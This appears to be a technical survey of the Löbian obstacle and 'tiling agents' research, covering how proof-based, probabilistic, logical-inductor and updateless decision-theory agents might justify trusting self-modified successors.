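Suppose an agent acts only if $T$ proves that the reactor will then stay safe for $\kappa$ steps. A parent is considering building a child that would take over after one step. The child will act only if $T$ proves that its action keeps the reactor safe for $\kappa$ steps from then on, so the parent can conclude that the reactor will be safe for $\kappa-1$ of them. If the parent can also show that the first step is safe, the total is $\kappa$ steps, and it may build the child. If $\kappa$ is 0, the parent has nothing to show. The child has the same theory and rule as its parent, so it can build a successor in the same way.

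An outsider can see by induction on $\kappa$ that this keeps the reactor safe indefinitely. If $\kappa$ is 0, the additional axioms are trivially true, so everything $T$ proves is true for $\kappa=0$. That makes the axioms true for $\kappa=1$, so everything $T$ proves is true for $\kappa=1$, and so on for every natural number.

The agent cannot complete this argument itself, or even prove that $\kappa$ is greater than 0. If it could, the axioms would give it unrestricted trust in every sentence that does not mention $\kappa$, and by Löb's theorem it would prove all of them, including the false ones. Under parametric polymorphism, the agent therefore can't prove that its guarantee covers even one step.

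### Assertible instead of true

*Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) begins with cases where the successor only reasons and does not act. A machine builds an assistant to look for a proof of a sentence $A$, which would permit the machine to act. When the assistant reports that it has found one, the machine knows that the assistant reasons correctly in PA, but it can conclude only that $A$ is provable, not that $A$ is true. It therefore has to check the whole proof line by line. The machine has the same problem with its own future proofs. It might have a short proof that a proof of $A$ exists, while the proof of $A$ itself is too long to write down.

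The designers could fix both cases by letting the machine act on "PA proves $A$" as well as on $A$. But the machine might prove only that $A$ is true or PA proves $A$, without being able to prove either one. Or it might need to prove that every number has some property, when it can prove only that PA proves this of each number separately. For example, PA can prove that, for every number $g$, PA proves that $g$ does not encode a proof of $0=1$. If $g$ does not encode such a proof, PA can confirm this by calculation. If it does, PA is inconsistent and proves everything. But PA cannot prove that no number encodes a proof of $0=1$, because that would prove its own consistency.

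Weaver addresses this by adding a notion of assertibility, where $\mathrm{As}(\varphi)$ means that the sentence $\varphi$ has a perfect rational justification. The system can prove that all its own theorems are assertible, and even that its own consistency is assertible. Weaver then adds a rule that if $\varphi$ permits an action, so does $\mathrm{As}(\varphi)$. This resolves all the cases above.

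To avoid a contradiction, the system has to leave out the principle $\mathrm{As}(\varphi) \to \varphi$, so the agent cannot infer in general that an assertible sentence is true. It also has to give up, where assertibility is concerned, the law that every sentence is either true or false. If the starting axioms are true, the system never proves that a false sentence of arithmetic is assertible. Consistent axioms are not enough for this guarantee. PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent is a consistent theory, but a system that starts from it proves that $0=1$ is assertible.

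Successors that act are harder to handle, because the first agent must approve all their decisions in advance. Weaver suggests that letting the successor only think could avoid this difficulty. If the successor can act, the first agent must prove that its own action makes the goal assertible to depth $\kappa_1$, meaning that "it is assertible that" is applied to the goal $\kappa_1$ times. The successor must prove the same of its own action, but only to depth $\kappa_2 = \kappa_1 - 1$. The first agent knows that whatever the successor proves is assertible, which adds one level and brings the depth to $\kappa_1$.

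As in parametric polymorphism, these numbers have no definite values. Weaver suggests thinking of $\kappa_1$ as "some unspecified very large number" and doubts that the problem as currently posed has any standard solution.

### Dropping one of Löb's conditions

Löb's theorem holds for any notion of knowledge or belief that satisfies the three facts about provability and allows self-referential sentences. Ahrenbach (2024) points out in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* that the standard logics of knowledge meet these conditions if their agents can consider sentences about their own knowledge. In these logics, the agent also knows that whatever it knows is true, so by Löb's theorem it knows every sentence, including false ones.

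Ahrenbach drops the third fact, so an agent can know something without knowing that it knows it. A weaker condition replaces it, that an agent never believes a sentence while also believing that it does not know that sentence. The agent can still know that its knowledge is true, which is the kind of trust the parent wanted, but it remains logically omniscient.

More seriously, self-reference leads to a contradiction even without the third fact. Let $\delta$ be the sentence "the agent does not know $\delta$". If the agent knew $\delta$, then $\delta$ would be true, so the agent would not know it. Therefore the agent does not know $\delta$, which makes $\delta$ true. This reasoning proves $\delta$ within the logic, and agents know every theorem, so the agent does know $\delta$, which is a contradiction. David Kaplan and Richard Montague published this paradox in 1960. Ahrenbach's logic blocks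 the derivation of Löb's theorem, but it cannot consistently include $\delta$ as long as knowledge implies truth and agents know every theorem. The argument does not apply to belief, because beliefs can be false, but for the same reason the logic does not let an agent conclude that its beliefs are true.

A theorem prover could not use this escape anyway. For an agent that relies on proofs in PA, the third fact is a theorem about proofs, which the designer cannot remove.

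### Asking for each proof when it is needed

*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* reduces the problem to a game in which a program $X$ must say whether it wants chocolate and whether it accepts another program $Y$, whose code it can read, as its successor. $X$ wins if it says yes to chocolate, every successor it accepts says yes to chocolate, every successor they accept does too, and so on. To keep the game simple, the program can find out instantly whether PA proves a given sentence.

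A program $X$ can win by refusing all successors, or by accepting only exact copies of itself, but then it could never accept an improvement. If it accepted $Y$ only when PA proves that $Y$ is a winner, it would refuse itself because of the Löbian obstacle. If it accepted $Y$ whenever PA proves "if $X$ is a winner, then $Y$ is a winner", it would accept every program, including those that refuse chocolate. If PA proves that sentence, then $X$ accepts $Y$, so by the definition of winning, $X$ can be a winner only if $Y$ is one too. So if the sentence is provable, it is true. PA proves this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves the sentence itself for every $Y$.

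One rule that works is for $X$ to accept $Y$ if PA proves that $Y$ cannot lose in fewer steps than $X$. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two if it accepts a successor that refuses chocolate, and so on. $X$ cannot lose in one step, so if PA is sound, no successor it accepts can either. $X$ therefore cannot lose in two steps, so neither can its successors, and by induction none of them ever loses. $X$ also accepts itself, because it obviously cannot lose in fewer steps than itself.

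In 2025 James Payor used the same game for a different solution. The program that refuses itself uses a demanding notion of a good successor: $X$ is good if every program in every chain of accepted successors starting with $X$ takes the chocolate. To prove this of itself, the program would have to prove in advance that all its future proofs about successors will be correct. Payor asks only that each successor come with a proof when it arrives:

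$$\mathrm{good}(X) \;\leftrightarrow\; X \text{ takes the chocolate} \;\wedge\; \forall Y\,\big(X \text{ accepts } Y \to \Box\,\mathrm{good}(Y)\big).$$

The definition refers to itself, but only inside a claim about provability, so Gödel's method can produce a formula that satisfies it. Payor's program, which we can call $B$, takes the chocolate and accepts $Y$ exactly when PA proves $\mathrm{good}(Y)$. Substituting $B$ into the definition gives

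$$\mathrm{good}(B) \;\leftrightarrow\; \forall Y\,\big(\Box\,\mathrm{good}(Y) \to \Box\,\mathrm{good}(Y)\big).$$

The right-hand side is trivially true, so PA proves $\mathrm{good}(B)$, and $B$ accepts itself. $B$ also accepts every program that PA can prove good in the original, stricter sense.

If PA is sound, every program in a chain that starts with $B$ takes the chocolate. Each accepted successor is provably good, and therefore good, so it takes the chocolate and accepts only successors that are provably good. But this argument again infers "true" from "provable", so $B$ cannot make it. Payor's construction changes what the agent has to prove, and the designer has to trust PA to conclude that a successor meeting the new requirement also meets the old one.

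The solution is also fragile. Consider a program $C$ that takes the chocolate and accepts $Y$ when PA proves that PA proves $\mathrm{good}(Y)$. If PA is sound, $C$ accepts exactly the same successors as $B$, so $B$ ought to accept it. To do so, PA would have to prove

$$\forall Y\,\big(\Box\Box\,\mathrm{good}(Y) \to \Box\,\mathrm{good}(Y)\big).$$

If $Y$ refuses chocolate, PA can disprove $\mathrm{good}(Y)$, and the formula amounts to $\Box\Box\bot \to \Box\bot$, where $\bot$ is a contradiction. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove this only if it proves $\Box\bot$, its own inconsistency. A sound theory does not prove that, so $B$ refuses $C$. Payor acknowledges that the change does not give the program general trust in its own theory, and that someone else proposed the idea thirteen years earlier.

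### Proofs of limited length

Real agents can search only for proofs up to some length, so the parent doesn't need to trust every proof that PA allows. Let $\Box_n\varphi$ mean that PA proves $\varphi$ in at most $n$ characters. For any particular $n$ and $\varphi$, PA proves $\Box_n\varphi \to \varphi$. If $\varphi$ has such a proof, then PA proves $\varphi$, and the implication follows. If it does not, PA proves $\neg\Box_n\varphi$ by a finite check of every string of up to $n$ characters, and the implication again follows.

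With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about $10^{170}$ strings of 100 characters, so this method is useless in practice. Pavel Pudlák found much shorter proofs that no PA proof shorter than $n$ ends in a contradiction. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) reports that the length of these shorter proofs is at most polynomial in $n$, and that Harvey Friedman proved it must grow at least as fast as $n^\varepsilon$ for some $\varepsilon > 0$. *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020) adds that for many theories with finitely many axioms, a program can write out such proofs in polynomial time.

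This kind of limited consistency is enough for the parent if a calculation can check the child's claims. If the child proved a false claim, the calculation would give a proof of its negation, and the two proofs together would give a contradiction. The parent can rule this out as long as $n$ is large enough to cover both proofs.

When proofs are bounded in length, a parent can vouch for a child with the same axioms, but the known bounds do not determine how long the parent's proof must be. Suppose the shortest proof for a child limited to $n$ characters took $n^2$ characters. A parent that could handle proofs of $10^{12}$ characters could then vouch for a child limited to $10^6$, which could vouch for one limited to 1,000, which could vouch for one limited to about 30. Each successor would again be weaker than its parent, this time in the length of proofs it could handle rather than in its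 axioms. If the shortest proof took slightly fewer than $n$ characters, parent and child could have the same limit.

The parent cannot avoid this cost with one short proof that covers every limit. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Let $p(k)$ be a claim about the number $k$, and let $f(k)$ be a computable limit on the length of proofs. If $f$ grows fast enough, then

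$$\text{if PA proves } \forall k\,\big(\Box_{f(k)}\,p(k) \to p(k)\big), \text{ then PA proves } \forall k > \hat{k}\;\, p(k)$$

for some number $\hat{k}$. Critch expects that in a well-designed proof system $f$ need only grow faster than the logarithm of $k$, which is roughly the number of characters it takes to write $k$ down. A limit of $f(k)=k$ would then be more than enough. For example, let $p(k)$ be "if a child with a limit of $k$ characters drains the coolant, the reactor stays safe". A parent that could trust all such children with one proof would also prove that draining the coolant is safe for every child above a certain limit.

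Pudlák's proofs are compatible with this theorem because they get longer as $n$ grows. A single proof for all $k$ would give a proof for each $k$ that is only about $\log k$ characters longer.

Critch's estimate of how fast $f$ must grow assumes that confirming a proof inside the system takes a second proof whose length is proportional to that of the first. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) replaces this assumption with a proved polynomial bound and shows that a bounded version of Löb's theorem still follows.

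The bounded theorem also applies to ordinary programs, where the self-reference that prevents a parent from trusting its child can lead two programs to cooperate. Critch's example is FairBot, which plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent whose code it can read. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof of at most $k$ characters that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise it defects. When two copies play each other, they cooperate for large enough $k$. This follows from the theorem because its condition is met: if there is a proof of at most $k$ characters that the copies cooperate, they find it and cooperate. One would expect both searches to fail, since each copy seems to be waiting for the other to commit first, and none of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists Critch asked gave a correct argument at first.

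Trusting a stronger successor probably requires longer proofs. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (Freund and Pakhomov, 2017) describes Pudlák's conjecture that a theory has no polynomial-length proofs of this limited kind of consistency for the stronger theory that adds its own consistency as an axiom. The paper shows that PA does have such proofs for a slightly stronger theory, which adds only a weakened statement of PA's consistency. A parent might therefore be able to use short proofs to vouch for a child with slightly stronger axioms, but not for one that assumes the full consistency of the parent's axioms.

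A proof of this kind is not independent evidence that PA is consistent, because an inconsistent theory would prove the same thing. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) makes this point about Gödel's theorem in general, noting that a theory's proof of its own consistency would be useless to anyone who did not already believe the theory was consistent. The parent already relies on PA whenever it acts, and the proof allows it to rely on the child's work to the same extent.

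### Does the obstacle matter for real systems?

The most obvious objection is that successful AI systems do not work by proving theorems. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) discusses the Löbian obstacle and grants that proof-based agents offer hope of provable ethical conditions, but points out that AI research owed its then-recent success to a shift from logic to statistical learning. That shift has since gone much further. A language model that edits its own training code does not need a proof before it acts, so Löb's theorem does not block the edit.

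Software engineers routinely prove facts about programs, although the general problem is undecidable, and other critics expect the Löbian obstacle to be equally harmless in practice. They are right about most software. An engineer who verifies a flight controller doesn't need to know that every theorem of some formal theory is true, because the controller does not act on theorems. The obstacle appears when the program being verified chooses its actions by reasoning as powerful as the verifier's. Designers who trust PA could still program the agent to accept any successor of a certain form, but they would have to specify the form in advance, and the agent could not extend its trust to an equally good design of a different form.

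*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the obstacle to language models that improve themselves. It concludes that such a system cannot fully certify a successor, and that this limits recursive self-improvement but does not rule it out. The first conclusion holds only if certification means a formal proof that the successor's reasoning is sound. Developers of current systems instead rely on tests, which can be wrong but are not subject to Löb's theorem.

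*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats the work on tiling more modestly, as a study of how agents might justify trusting successors they cannot fully simulate. It leaves open whether safeguards still work when systems based on language models repeatedly revise their own method of improvement.

In their abstract, reproduced in the 2013 announcement *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff write that their technical methods can avoid the obstacle but that "the underlying puzzles of rational coherence are thus only partially addressed". They also left open how a self-modifying agent should make decisions when it reasons with probabilities, which is the more realistic case. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to that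 case.

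## Can an uncertain reasoner trust its successors?

A proof-based agent cannot infer that a statement is true from the fact that its successor proved it. An agent that acts on probabilities only has to expect that when its successor is 95% sure of something, it is true at least about 95% of the time. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong showed that Löb's theorem does not rule out this kind of trust.

### Löb's theorem with probabilities

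Let $B_p\varphi$ mean "this system gives $\varphi$ a probability of at least $p$". If Löb's theorem carried over to $B_p$, any system that proved $B_p\varphi \to \varphi$ for some $p$ above zero would also prove $\varphi$.

Armstrong went through Löb's proof and found the step that fails. When PA proves a sentence, it can also prove that it does so. A system with probabilities needs some slack here. If it gives a sentence a probability of at least 0.91, it can be nearly certain that the figure is at least 0.90, but not that it is at least 0.91. Now suppose the system proves $B_{0.8}\varphi \to \varphi$, and take a self-referential sentence $\psi$ that amounts to $B_{0.90}\psi \to \varphi$. Löb's steps lead only to

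$$B_{0.91}\psi \to \varphi.$$

To conclude $\psi$, the system would need the same line with 0.90. The proof stops here if there is any slack, however small.

Armstrong also gave a counterexample, since some other proof might have worked. Suppose the system has proved that $2^{67}-1$ is composite. It can then prove that it gives "composite" a probability above 0.99. If it also knows that its probabilities for a sentence and its negation add up to 1, it can prove that it gives "prime" less than 0.01. It can therefore prove the sentence "if I give 'prime' at least 0.9, then the number is prime", because it can prove that the first part is false. It does this without proving that the number is prime. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove "if PA proves X, then X" only if it also proves X.

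Armstrong's argument removes the obstacle but does not construct an agent that trusts its successors. It assumes that a system can have coherent probabilities and know them almost exactly, which must be proved separately.

### Probabilities that describe themselves

Tarski's theorem shows that a language as rich as arithmetic cannot define which of its own sentences are true. At a 2013 workshop hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found that such a language can still describe the probabilities of its own sentences, as long as the description is very slightly inexact. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls this result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

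An exact description is impossible. It would require, for every sentence $\varphi$ and all fractions $a$ and $b$,

$$a < P(\varphi) < b \;\iff\; P\big(a < P(\varphi) < b\big) = 1,$$

so that the system is certain of a claim about its own probabilities exactly when the claim is true. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* shows how this fails for a sentence $G$ that amounts to "$P(G) < 1$". If $P(G)$ is below 1, the system is certain that it is, which makes it certain of $G$, so $P(G)$ is 1. If $P(G)$ is 1, the system is certain of $G$, and therefore certain that $P(G)$ is below 1, so $P(G)$ must be below 1.

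Christiano and colleagues keep only the left-to-right direction, which says that when a probability lies strictly between two fractions, the system is certain that it does. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* illustrates this with the statement "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." If the system gave the statement more than 30%, it would be certain that it had, so it would judge the statement false and give it 0 instead. If it gave the statement less than 30%, it would be certain that the statement was true and give it 1 instead. It must therefore give the statement exactly 30%. The system is then certain that the figure is between 29.99% and 30.01%, but not which side of 30% it falls on, and it assigns a 30% probability to the figure being slightly below 30%.

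To prove that such probabilities exist, Christiano and colleagues start with any coherent assignment $P$ and list all the true statements of the form $a < P(\varphi) < b$. They then consider the assignments that give probability 1 to every statement on the list. By a fixed point theorem, at least one assignment gives probability 1 to every statement on its own list.

The proof does not show how to compute this assignment. No program could compute it, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out computable probabilities that are coherent over all of arithmetic. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* later presented an assignment that a program can approach in the limit, but an agent using it could never determine how close its current probabilities were to that limit.

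The system also cannot be certain of the general principle that its beliefs about its probabilities are correct. It accepts every instance of the principle, but giving the principle itself a probability of 1 would lead to a contradiction. The general principle would be useful to a parent reasoning about whatever its child might come to believe.

Readers of *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* pointed out a further difficulty with decisions. Let $G$ be the sentence "$P(G) < 0.1$", so that $P(G)$ is exactly 0.1 and $G$ is false. Option A pays 10 if $G$ is false and nothing if it is true, and option B pays 5. The agent ought to take A. But suppose it is certain that it will take B. It then gives taking A probability zero, so nothing constrains its beliefs about what would be true if it took A. It may believe that $G$ would probably be true if it took A, value A at less than 5, and take B, as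 it expected to.

### Trusting one's later beliefs

A program can compute the prices of a logical inductor, so an agent could at least have such beliefs. Garrabrant and colleagues prove two theorems about what an inductor expects of its own later prices. Let $f(n)$ be some day after day $n$, such as $2n$ or $2^n$, and let $\mathbb{E}_n$ be the inductor's expectation on day $n$. One theorem is that the inductor does not expect its prices to move in any particular direction. For any sequence of sentences $\varphi_n$ that an efficient program can write out,

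$$\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi_n) \approx_n \mathbb{E}_n\big(\mathbb{P}_{f(n)}(\varphi_n)\big),$$

where $\approx_n$ means that the difference vanishes as $n$ grows.

An inductor can expect its later price for $\varphi$ to equal today's price without trusting its later beliefs. Suppose it gives $\varphi$ a probability of one half and expects to learn later whether $\varphi$ is true, but also expects to then give $\varphi$ probability 0 if it is true and 1 if it is false. Its expected later price is one half, the same as today's, even though it expects its later belief about $\varphi$ to be completely wrong.

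An inductor would trust its later self if, on the supposition that it will later give $\varphi$ a probability above $p$, it now gives $\varphi$ a probability of at least $p$. In this simple form, the condition is undesirable. For example, $\varphi$ might amount to "my later probability for this sentence will be below $p$". On the supposition that the later probability is above $p$, $\varphi$ is false, so a good reasoner should give it a probability near 0. The supposition provides exact information about the later probability, and the later self did not have that information when it set the probability.

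Garrabrant and colleagues therefore blur the supposition. Let $\mathrm{Ind}_\delta(x>p)$ be 0 if $x$ is at most $p$, 1 if $x$ is at least $p+\delta$, and rise in a straight line in between. Let $\mathbb{1}(\varphi)$ be 1 if $\varphi$ is true and 0 if it is false. The self-trust theorem is

$$\mathbb{E}_n\Big(\mathbb{1}(\varphi_n)\cdot \mathrm{Ind}_{\delta_n}\big(\mathbb{P}_{f(n)}(\varphi_n)>p_n\big)\Big) \;\gtrsim_n\; p_n\cdot \mathbb{E}_n\Big(\mathrm{Ind}_{\delta_n}\big(\mathbb{P}_{f(n)}(\varphi_n)>p_n\big)\Big),$$

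where $\gtrsim_n$ means that the left side is at least as large as the right, apart from an error that vanishes as $n$ grows. For example, suppose the inductor thinks there is a 20% chance that its later price for $\varphi$ will be clearly above 0.95, and otherwise expects a price well below that. It must then give a probability of at least about $0.95 \times 0.2 = 0.19$ to the event that the price is high and $\varphi$ is true. So it thinks that if it becomes confident of $\varphi$, it will be right at least 95% of the time, even if it considers $\varphi$ unlikely today.

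This is close to the guarantee that the proof-based parent needed about its child but could not get. But the theorem doesn't give a day by which the error will be small, and it covers only the later prices of the same inductor. Trusting a successor with a different design would require a separate argument.

### From beliefs to actions

An agent that trusts its later beliefs may still not trust its later choices, because a choice also depends on what the agent expects from actions it will not take. Those expectations might never be tested.

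A limited tiling result for logical inductors shows what it takes to close this gap. On each turn the agent picks 0 or 1, and a known formula gives the utility of any infinite sequence of picks. The agent estimates the value of each action, assuming that it makes all the later picks itself, and takes the better one. It could instead hand its next few picks to some other efficient program, $B$, and then resume. For any fixed number of turns, the agent's expected gain from doing this shrinks to zero or becomes negative as time goes on. (The theorem rescales utility so that the effect of a single pick does not itself fade to nothing.)

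For one turn, the argument compares four expectations:

$$\mathbb{E}(\text{"my pick"}) \approx \mathbb{E}(\text{the pick I make}) \ge \mathbb{E}(\text{the pick } B \text{ makes}) \approx \mathbb{E}(\text{"}B\text{'s pick"}).$$

The quotation marks mean that the agent is considering a pick by its description, without having worked out whether it is 0 or 1. The first comparison is an assumption. The middle one holds because the agent takes the action it rates higher, and the last holds because the agent has time to run $B$. For two turns, the agent uses the equality between its expectation today and the expectation it expects to have tomorrow. Tomorrow it would rate its own next pick at least as highly as $B$'s, so it already does today. The same step extends the result to any fixed number of turns.

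The agent has to work out $B$'s picks in advance, so the result covers only programs simple enough for the agent to simulate. $B$ cannot base its picks on a complicated environment or on the inductor's later prices. By the Vingean principle, a successor worth having would break these restrictions.

The assumption can also fail, for example when the environment penalises whichever action it predicts the agent will pick. The agent then expects zero from "my pick" but one half from either specific action, because it cannot tell which one will be penalised. The assumption must hold even after recent picks that the agent would never have made, but an agent gets no feedback from actions it doesn't take. This problem is worst for changes to its own code, which it may never have tried.

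Long plans are difficult too. One exposition of the result uses the example of a swimmer deciding whether to set out for an island that keeps receding. The swimmer may be sure that anyone who kept swimming would arrive, and still stay on land for fear of giving up on the way. Someone who is 99.9% sure of carrying on at each of 1,000 points, and treats them as independent, is only 37% sure of carrying on at all of them. A longer plan needs more such steps in the proof, and the inductor may not learn to trust them all quickly enough. Forgetting can also cause trouble, since the agent's later self may judge a plan without information the agent has now.

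### Updateless decision theory

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues begin without the inductor and ask which decision rule an agent would have no reason to change. They say that one decision-maker trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance, and that an agent tiles if it trusts its future self. This definition of trust also covers a person deciding whether to trust an AI system, or an AI system that is content to let people make their own decisions.

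They use updateless decision theory, or UDT, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. A UDT agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in. The standard example is a game with Omega, a perfect predictor who tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for \$10. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent \$100, but only if the agent would have handed over the \$10 after heads. Once the agent sees heads, paying is a pure loss, and the two most popular decision theories, causal and evidential, advise against it. Before the toss, however, an agent that would pay expects

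$$0.5 \times 100 - 0.5 \times 10 = 45$$

dollars, and one that would refuse expects nothing. An agent that is going to refuse would therefore like to change itself before the toss into one that pays, so its decision theory does not tile. A UDT agent pays.

Let $\pi$ be a policy, which assigns an action to every possible observation, including anything the agent remembers. Let $\pi^*$ be the policy the agent actually follows, $u$ its utility and $p$ its prior probabilities, from before it observed anything. Dai's original version, UDT 1.0, chooses one action at a time:

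$$\pi^*(o) = \arg\max_a\, \mathbb{E}_p\big(u \mid \pi^*(o)=a\big).$$

UDT 1.1, which Dai proposed in 2010, chooses the whole policy at once:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi\, \mathbb{E}_p\big(u \mid \pi^*=\pi\big).$$

UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 differ when an agent has to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets doing so, and then presses one again, knowing that it is the second time. It gets \$10 for two greens, \$5 for two reds and nothing otherwise. If a UDT 1.0 agent thinks there is an 80% chance that it presses red the other time, it values green at $0.2 \times 10 = 2$ dollars and red at $0.8 \times 5 = 4$, so it presses red. A UDT 1.1 agent compares complete policies, so it presses green both times.

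### Three tiling theorems

The theorem for UDT 1.1 assumes only Policy Fairness, the condition that a policy's value depends only on its outward behaviour. For any self-modifying policy, another policy behaves the same way without modifying anything. For example, a robot that would have rewired itself with a soldering iron can instead pretend to use the iron, then make the choices that the new wiring would have forced. Under Policy Fairness, the two policies are equally good, so UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself.

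Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent has already settled every later choice in one enormous calculation, so it has no successor to trust in any interesting sense. A UDT 1.0 agent works out each choice separately and can be unsure of the others, which fits the Vingean principle better.

Their first theorem for UDT 1.0 adds an assumption called Policy Coordination. Under this assumption, if a policy is at least as good overall as the one the agent follows, each action in that policy must also look at least as good to the agent as the action it takes. The two-button example violates the assumption, because pressing green twice is better than pressing red twice, but green looks worse on each press. When the assumption holds, the agent has no reason to modify itself, because its own policy without the modifications is just as good overall and so each action in that policy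 looks just as good. Demski and colleagues object that, in their own argument, the agent trusts itself only because they have assumed that it thinks its decisions are good.

Their last theorem derives the trust from the agent's knowledge of how it decides. It has five assumptions:

- **Limited Self-Modification.** Each modification changes the agent's choice for exactly one other observation, and the new choice is not another modification.
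- **Fine-Grained Fairness.** A modification is worth the same as an ordinary action that looks identical, given that the agent would make the forced choice anyway.
- **Faith in Joint Argmax.** If the agent plans to make the later choice that belongs to the best pair of choices, without knowing which one it is, it expects at least the value of the best pair.
- **Action Coordination.** The agent is certain that the best later choice, judged by itself, is also the one in the best pair.
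- **Knowledge of Decision Procedure.** The agent is certain that it will use UDT 1.0, though not what it will choose.

For example, a rover can charge its battery or wait, and if it meets a ravine later, it can cross or make a detour. It assigns these values:

| | Cross later | Detour later |
|---|---|---|
| **Charge now** | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| **Wait now** | 0.4 | 0.5 |

It could also charge while rewiring itself to make the detour. The proof that it has no reason to do this goes as follows:

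1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, the rewiring is worth the same as charging when the rover would make the detour anyway, which is 0.6.
2. This is at most the value of the best pair, 0.8.
3. By Faith in Joint Argmax, charging now and later making whatever choice belongs to the best pair is worth at least 0.8.
4. By Action Coordination, that later choice is the one UDT 1.0 will pick at the ravine.
5. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the rover already knows that it will do what UDT 1.0 picks, so simply charging is worth at least 0.8.

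Rewiring itself to cross would also be worth only 0.8, so the rover does not strictly prefer that either. Step 4 can fail even in this case, because UDT 1.0 evaluates the later choice using the rover's prior, and the detour looks better if that prior gives charging a probability below one third.

The restriction on modifications is severe, as Demski and colleagues acknowledge. They expect they can loosen it, but not remove it for agents that learn, because an agent can never finish observing the results of a permanent change to itself. The rover can fix a choice in advance, but it can't give itself a better way of choosing. Self-modification is never an improvement here, as in the theorem of Everitt and colleagues.

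### Knowing how good an unknown move will be

The proof technically satisfies the Vingean principle because the rover does not have to know whether it will cross the ravine. But step 3 requires the rover to know how good its choice will be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and consider it "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle".

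This is where the omniscience is hidden. Suppose the rover favours crossing today, but the choice at the ravine will take a long calculation, which it thinks has a 25% chance of coming out wrong. It then expects

$$0.75 \times 0.8 + 0.25 \times 0.6 = 0.75$$

from leaving the choice to its later self, and 0.8 from rewiring itself to cross. So it rewires itself. A logically omniscient agent would never be in this position, because it would already know the result of the calculation.

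The proof assumes that the agent doesn't underestimate the value of its later choice, though overestimating it does no harm. An agent can learn from experience that its highest estimates tend to be too high, a bias called the optimizer's curse. It will then expect less from "whatever comes out best" than its highest estimate. Unless it also corrects that estimate, it violates the assumption, even though its view of its own record is accurate.

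The proof also uses expectations about expectations, so the agent must be able to assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. Demski and colleagues suggest Christiano's framework for this but note that it is not computationally feasible.

### Proposals for computational uncertainty

Demski and colleagues prefer the term "computational uncertainty" for logical uncertainty, and they would start from logical induction to handle it. This conflicts with updateless decision theory (UDT). A UDT agent does what it would have committed to under its prior. If that prior came from a logical inductor's earliest prices, which are its first probabilities and can be almost anything, the agent would be following commitments it made before it had done any reasoning.

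They want the agent to use what it has worked out unless it has a good reason not to. They illustrate this with a variant of Omega's game, in which the coin is biased, every bias is equally likely at the start, and the agent sees some practice tosses first. Suppose it sees 18 heads in 18 tosses. The chance of heads on the next toss is then 19/20. If Omega asks only what the agent would do after seeing these tosses, a policy of paying is worth

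$$\tfrac{1}{20}\times 100 - \tfrac{19}{20}\times 10 = -4.5$$

dollars, so UDT 1.1 refuses. It pays only when the chance of heads is below 10/11. But suppose Omega, after tails, pays \$100 with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying, averaged over all the practice tosses it might have seen. UDT 1.1 then pays whatever the tosses were, because paying in any one case raises its reward in all of them. So it already ignores evidence only when there is something to gain by it. Demski and colleagues would like an agent to treat the results of its own calculations in the same way, but they do not know how to guarantee this.

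One difficulty is saying what such an agent observes. Thinking changes its beliefs without any new observation, so Demski and colleagues propose treating its complete list of beliefs as the observation. But a logical inductor sets prices, which serve as its probabilities, for only finitely many sentences each day, and a sentence describing the whole list is much longer than any sentence on it. The inductor therefore has no meaningful probability for what its complete list of beliefs will be tomorrow.

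Sam Eisenstat's unpublished proposal, Bayesian logical induction, gives these long sentences probabilities too. Let $Q$ be a possible list of tomorrow's prices, and $Q[\varphi]$ the price of $\varphi$ on that list. On the supposition that $Q$ is the list, today's probability for $\varphi$ must be $Q[\varphi]$. Today's probabilities must also balance:

$$\mathbb{P}_{n-1}(\varphi) = \sum_Q \mathbb{P}_{n-1}(\text{tomorrow's list is } Q)\; Q[\varphi].$$

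If the agent thinks a night's calculation is equally likely to move the price of $\varphi$ to 0.9 or 0.1, today's price must be 0.5. The change that follows is then an ordinary Bayesian update on seeing tomorrow's prices. However, an agent could also satisfy these conditions by being certain that tomorrow's prices will equal today's. Whenever it changed its mind, it would then learn something it had thought impossible. Demski and colleagues conclude that the proposal still needs more requirements.

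It also leaves open what the agent should expect from actions it might take, which UDT needs. They conjecture that a few further conditions would be enough, such as that the expected value of the sum of two quantities equals the sum of their expected values. Demski and Martín Soto had earlier produced a version of UDT for logical inductors, but it was not very good and did not lead to a tiling theorem.

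### Errors that vanish on average

A preliminary note from 2026, *Tiling Without Omniscience*, addresses the assumption about unknown choices. It first allows the agent to underestimate the best pair by $\varepsilon$. This error does not grow in the rest of the proof, so the agent prefers a modification by at most $\varepsilon$. In the example, the rover undervalues its later choice by 0.05 and prefers the rewiring by 0.05.

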